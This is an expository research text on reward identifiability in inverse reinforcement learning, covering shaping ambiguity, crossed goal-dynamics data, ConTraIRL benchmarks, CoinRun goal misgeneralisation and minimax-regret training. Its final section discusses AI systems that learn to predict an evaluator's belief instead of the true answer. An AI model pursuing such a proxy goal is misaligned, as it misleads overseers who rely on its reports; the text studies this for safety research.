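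The reward r(s,c,a) now depends on the room s, the layout c and the action a, so it has eight entries. A soft-optimal policy determines four independent numbers. By Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues, the observer can add the shaping term

v(s,c) − γ·E[v(s',c)]

for any function v of the room and the layout, so four numbers remain free. Nothing in the data prevents the agent from liking room 2 in layout A and room 1 in layout B.

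In this description, "the goal is fixed" becomes the assumption that the reward ignores the layout. If the true reward and a false one both ignore it, the shaping term between them must be the same in A and B:

v(s,A) − γ·E_A[v(s',A)] = v(s,B) − γ·E_B[v(s',B)] for every action.

This is the equation that defines a value-distinguishing pair, and its only solutions for A and B are constants. The theorem about two environments therefore also applies to one environment with a restricted reward. The restriction serves the same purpose as assuming that an agent's reward depends only on which room it is in.

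The survey makes this assumption for robots that learn in simulation and then work in the real world, where the context changes the dynamics "but likely not the reward". It also treats each patient in a hospital as a context, because patients react differently to the same treatment. Suppose a physician prescribes a milder drug to older patients. She may want the same outcome for everyone but expect older patients to tolerate the stronger drug badly, or she may mind side effects more when the patient is old. In the second case, an observer who assumes that her reward ignores age will misread her, whether we describe her as having two goals or one goal that refers to age.

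We can also put the goal into the state. Let g be either "be in room 2" or "be in room 1", and write the reward as R(s,g,a). There is now one reward function, which never changes. But g has become a variable that no action affects, like the weather, so by the result of Rolland and colleagues the observer can add a separate constant h(g) to the rewards for each goal without changing behaviour in any environment. (Since g stays the same from one step to the next, this constant is the shaping term for v(s,g) = h(g)/(1 − γ).)

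The true rewards for the two goals are (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0), but (10, 10, 11, 11) and (1, 1, 0, 0) fit the demonstrations just as well. Under the second pair, the agent is much better off with the goal "be in room 2", although under the true rewards it does equally well with either goal.

The undetermined constant for each goal matters if somebody can choose between the goals. Suppose a worker sorts parcels in the morning and letters in the afternoon. From records of her work, an observer can learn how she likes to do each job, but not which job she would rather have. A language model's reward has an undetermined constant for each prompt for the same reason, since the prompt sets the goal and the model cannot change it. Reward differences within one goal can still be compared with differences within another if λ is the same for both. With suitable environments, the observer can learn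 that being in the right room matters three times as much to an agent with one goal as to an agent with the other.

If the state contains both the goal and the dynamics, all the data come from one environment with one reward. Goals and dynamics then differ only in which entries of that reward we assume are equal.

### Crossed and uncrossed data

Write d for the dynamics and g for the goal, and assume that the reward for a given goal ignores the dynamics. A soft-optimal agent with goal g under dynamics d satisfies

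r_g(s,a) = λ log π_dg(a|s) + v_dg(s) − γ·E_d[v_dg(s')].

Each pair of a goal and dynamics has its own unknown value function v_dg. The equations for two pairs constrain each other only if they have the same left-hand side, which means the pairs must share a goal.

If every new environment brings a new goal, no two equations have the same reward on the left-hand side. The observer can then choose each value function freely, so even a thousand pairings of goal and environment leave each reward as ambiguous as a single demonstration would. An observer who doesn't notice that the goals differ can do even worse, since the test for a shared goal does not always detect the difference.

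If the data are instead crossed, each goal appears under several dynamics, so the data for any one goal are those of a demonstrator with a fixed goal in several environments. We can then apply the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues to each goal separately, using only the environments in which that goal appears. The table gives three designs for the two rooms.

| Pairings observed | What the data fix for "be in room 2" | What the data fix for "be in room 1" |
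|---|---|---|
| "Room 2" in A, "room 1" in B | The reward up to shaping in A | Only that the agent doesn't care which button it presses |
| "Room 2" in A and B, "room 1" in A | The reward up to a constant | The reward up to shaping in A |
| Both goals in A and B | The reward up to a constant | The reward up to a constant |

In the middle row, the observer has seen every pairing except the goal "be in room 1" in environment B. Seeing the goal and the environment separately is not enough to predict behavior when they are combined. The false reward (2, 3, 0, −1) fits every demonstration the observer has seen of this goal but, as before, wrongly predicts a preference for "switch" in room 1 of B. Demonstrations of another goal in B help the observer learn what the buttons do there, but they give no information about this goal's reward.

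We can fill the gap by also assuming that the goal changes only how much the agent values each room, and not how much it likes particular buttons. The two rewards then differ by a function of the room alone. In A, a shaping term that depends only on the room must be constant, so if the inferred reward for one goal is wrong by a shaping term, the reward for the other is wrong by the same term, up to a constant. The demonstrations of "be in room 2" in B rule out that term for one goal and hence for both, so three pairings are as informative as four.

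The savings grow with the number of goals. On the grid of 25 cells, demonstrating ten goals leaves 250 numbers undetermined. Demonstrating each goal in a second, suitable environment as well reduces these to ten, one constant per goal, but takes 20 sets of demonstrations. If the goals differ only in how they value the cells, 11 sets are enough, covering all ten goals in the original grid and one of them in the second environment.

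All of this assumes that the observer knows which demonstrations share a goal, which unlabelled logs reveal only through the demonstrators' choices.

### Unseen pairings in practice

Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, try to fill in missing pairings of dynamics and goal for simulated robots. The dynamics vary because some joints or legs don't work, and the goals vary in direction and sometimes speed. The learner gets one complete demonstration for each source pairing and must act well in target pairings it has not seen. Gui and colleagues require that the target's dynamics appear in at least one source pairing and its goal in at least one other. The middle row of the table above meets this requirement, so the requirement does not in general guarantee that the data identify the target's reward.

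The swimming robot has the smallest grid:

| | Only joint 1 works | Only joint 2 works | All joints work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swim forward | Target | Source | Target |
| Swim backward | Source | Target | Source |

The demonstrations contain states but no actions. Each state is labelled with its dynamics, its goal and one of 20 phases, which mark how far the behaviour has progressed. The learner also gets "anchors", a random 20 percent of the states from one expert demonstration of each target pairing.

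The method has one encoder for dynamics and another for goals, and each turns a state into a short list of numbers. Training alternates between three steps:

1. Adjust the dynamics encoder so that expert states with the same dynamics and phase get similar numbers even when their goals differ, and adjust the goal encoder in the corresponding way.
2. Adjust both encoders so that they separate the expert's states from the learner's.
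3. Reward the learner for states that resemble the expert's average at the same phase, adding the resemblance in dynamics to the resemblance in goal, and improve its policy on this reward.

For a swimmer that must swim forward using only joint 1, the method takes the dynamics average from the demonstration with joint 1 and the goal average from the demonstration of swimming forward. Gui and colleagues compared the method with three others. TraIRL learns one representation for all the environments, SFM matches the features that the expert will encounter, and PCIL uses a contrastive method with a single encoder. The scores in the table are averaged over the target pairings, and a score of 1 means the learner did as well as the expert under the true reward.

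| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Walker | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| PCIL | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| SFM | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| TraIRL | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| ConTraIRL with one encoder | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.58 | – |

When only the dynamics varied, TraIRL did as well as ConTraIRL, with scores of 0.96 to 0.98, so its difficulty is due to the changing goals. In a harder test, a robot arm had to feed a person, give them a drink or scratch an itch, with a pillar in one of ten places. ConTraIRL succeeded in 62 percent of attempts at unseen pairings of task and pillar position, while the best of the three other methods succeeded in 31 percent.

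The collapse with one encoder shows that Gui and colleagues' method needs separate representations of the goal and the dynamics. They take it as evidence that such separation is needed in general, but PCIL scores about 0.9 with a single encoder that receives both together.

The anchors matter more than the encoders. On the half-cheetah, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.53 when the researchers cut the share of target states from 20 to 10 percent, and to 0.27 at 5 percent. With no target states it was 0.04, and none of the other methods scored above 0.06. An observer who had identified the reward up to a constant and knew the target's dynamics would need no target states. Part of the difficulty is that a robot with a different set of working legs passes through body positions that no source demonstration contains, so the reward is learned without demonstration data for those positions. A run with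 anchors but no source demonstrations would show how much the other pairings contribute.

Gui and colleagues prove that the quantity the encoders maximise lies between a quarter of and twice the total distance between the expert's and the learner's occupancies (how often each visits each state), measured once for the dynamics and once for the goal. This result doesn't identify the demonstrator's reward, and for an unseen pairing, matching occupancies exactly can produce the wrong behaviour. The only source demonstration with joint 1 swims backward, so a learner that matched its states exactly would swim backward too. The dynamics encoder has to discard the direction, and because no two source pairings in the swimmer share their dynamics, it can learn to do this only from the anchors. The separation is also incomplete, since a simple classifier could guess the goal from the dynamics encoder's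 output 44 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

The learned reward also takes the dynamics label as an input, so it can give the same state a different reward when a different joint fails, even though the goal is the same. If "the goal is fixed" means that the reward ignores the dynamics, ConTraIRL does not make that assumption, and its output is closer to a separate imitation target for each pairing of goal and dynamics than to one reward per goal. The swimmer result fits this reading, because the method scores highest there although the sources show "swim forward" under only one kind of dynamics, the weakest coverage of any goal in the benchmark.

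### The coin at the end of the level

Two goals can be impossible to tell apart even across a very large number of environments. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

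The agents sometimes picked up the coin anyway, because it lay in their way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

Even with a fixed goal and 100,000 layouts, the theorem about two environments doesn't settle which reward the agent is pursuing, because "get the coin" and "reach the end" give the same reward in every training level. If we count the coin's position as part of the state, the two rewards differ only in states where the coin is elsewhere, and the training data contains none of those states. If we count it as part of the layout, "get the coin" is not a fixed goal, since moving the coin changes which places are good. An observer who assumed that the reward ignores the layout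 would then conclude that the agent's goal is to reach the end.

In terms of known features, the reward is w₁ for being at the coin plus w₂ for being at the end. The two features are equal in every training level because the coin is always at the end, so behaviour there depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. Adding more obstacles, enemies or levels of this kind doesn't help separate the weights. At least some levels must have the coin somewhere else.

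The same can happen in the two rooms if a coin always lies in room 2. An agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is room 2 then behave identically in A, in B and under swapped controls. If the coin is in room 1 of environment A instead, the two agents tend to head for different rooms, so the observer can tell them apart from a long enough log.

Langosco and colleagues compare their result to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, specifically Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability, which observing behavior in more environments can remove. The comparison is close, but moving the coin after training can only show an observer which goal the agent has. A developer who wants the agent to have the right goal must move the coin during training.

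When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably in the tests, and more randomisation helped more. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. In a maze with cheese in the upper right corner, however, the agent kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region.

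The CoinRun agent might have had a third goal, which was to reach the end wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward produced its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. Methods that infer a goal from an agent's estimates of future reward can therefore give a different result (here, "reach the wall") from methods that use its behaviour ("move right").

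### How many levels must separate the goals?

These experiments are now part of the field's history, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin as its example of goal misgeneralisation. More recent work studies how much of the training must distinguish between the goals, and which goal an agent adopts when none of it does.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares a true goal, such as "go to the cheese", with a proxy goal, such as "go to the corner". A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible result on the true goal by more than a set amount.

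Training can provably produce an agent with the wrong goal when only a few levels distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. Suppose the best possible score in any level is 1 and distinguishing levels make up 1 percent of training. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average. Since training never finds a perfect policy, it may well stop at one that scores 0.01 below the best, and that policy could have the wrong goal. An observer of a demonstrator has an advantage because it can identify the informative level and ask for more demonstrations there.

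In two of the three maze tasks, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10 percent of levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 percent was enough.

Their alternative trains the agent on levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the method shows it more of those levels. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within a small tolerance of the minimum will also score within that tolerance of the best possible score after deployment, whichever levels it meets. The strongest version worked in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, but it relied on a separate program to compute the exact best score for each maze. With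 estimated scores, it did worse than standard training in a task with keys and chests. Without any distinguishing levels, the method could still succeed if it could create them by editing other levels.

This requires a reward that is correct in the unusual levels, but the developers do not need to know in advance what the proxy is.

### Which goal does the agent adopt?

If nothing in training separates the possible goals, which one the agent learns depends on the learning algorithm and the agent's history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Twelve learned one goal and 96 learned two in succession. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and ran each pair 100 times. An agent trained to find a red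 cross could have learned to seek its shape or its colour, and a choice between a black cross and a red ring tests which one it follows.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the probability of an agent picking one object over another depends on the difference between their scores. This is the soft-optimal formula for a single choice, so the data determine the scores only up to an added constant. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in 90 percent of the remaining pairs. This measure checks only which object an agent prefers, so it doesn't show that the formula gets the strength of the preference right.

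Shape generally mattered more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar test. Their agent learned to find a yellow line and, when offered a yellow gem and a red line, chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Agents therefore don't always prefer the same feature.

Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not include. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Swapping the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Even an observer who knows the reward from the latest training stage therefore cannot assume that the agent pursues it elsewhere.

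### When nobody can label the cases that differ

Some pairs of goals differ only in situations where the developers can't tell which behaviour is right. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study an AI system that learns to answer questions from an evaluator's feedback. Two goals fit this training: giving the answer that the system believes, and giving the answer that the evaluator will believe. The paper calls this goal-environment ambiguity, which it defines as two goals having the same optimal policies under all the training conditions.

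In one example from Friedl and colleagues, a system learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the system may learn to predict the engineer's label rather than whether the code is correct. These two goals lead to different judgments on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator if the method accepts any agent that does perfectly under the training conditions and the evaluator errs somewhere outside them. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that does perfectly both in training and outside it will predict the evaluator.

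The cases that would separate the goals are those in which the evaluator is wrong. Developers could plant subtle errors in the code, so that they know the right label when the engineer doesn't. This would rule out the goal "predict the engineer", but not "predict someone who knows about the planted errors". The latter goal differs from honesty only on errors that nobody planted or found.

The theorem for an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training shows that the wrong goal is possible, not that it is likely. It also does not cover methods that favor an honest agent in some other way, for example by examining what happens inside it.
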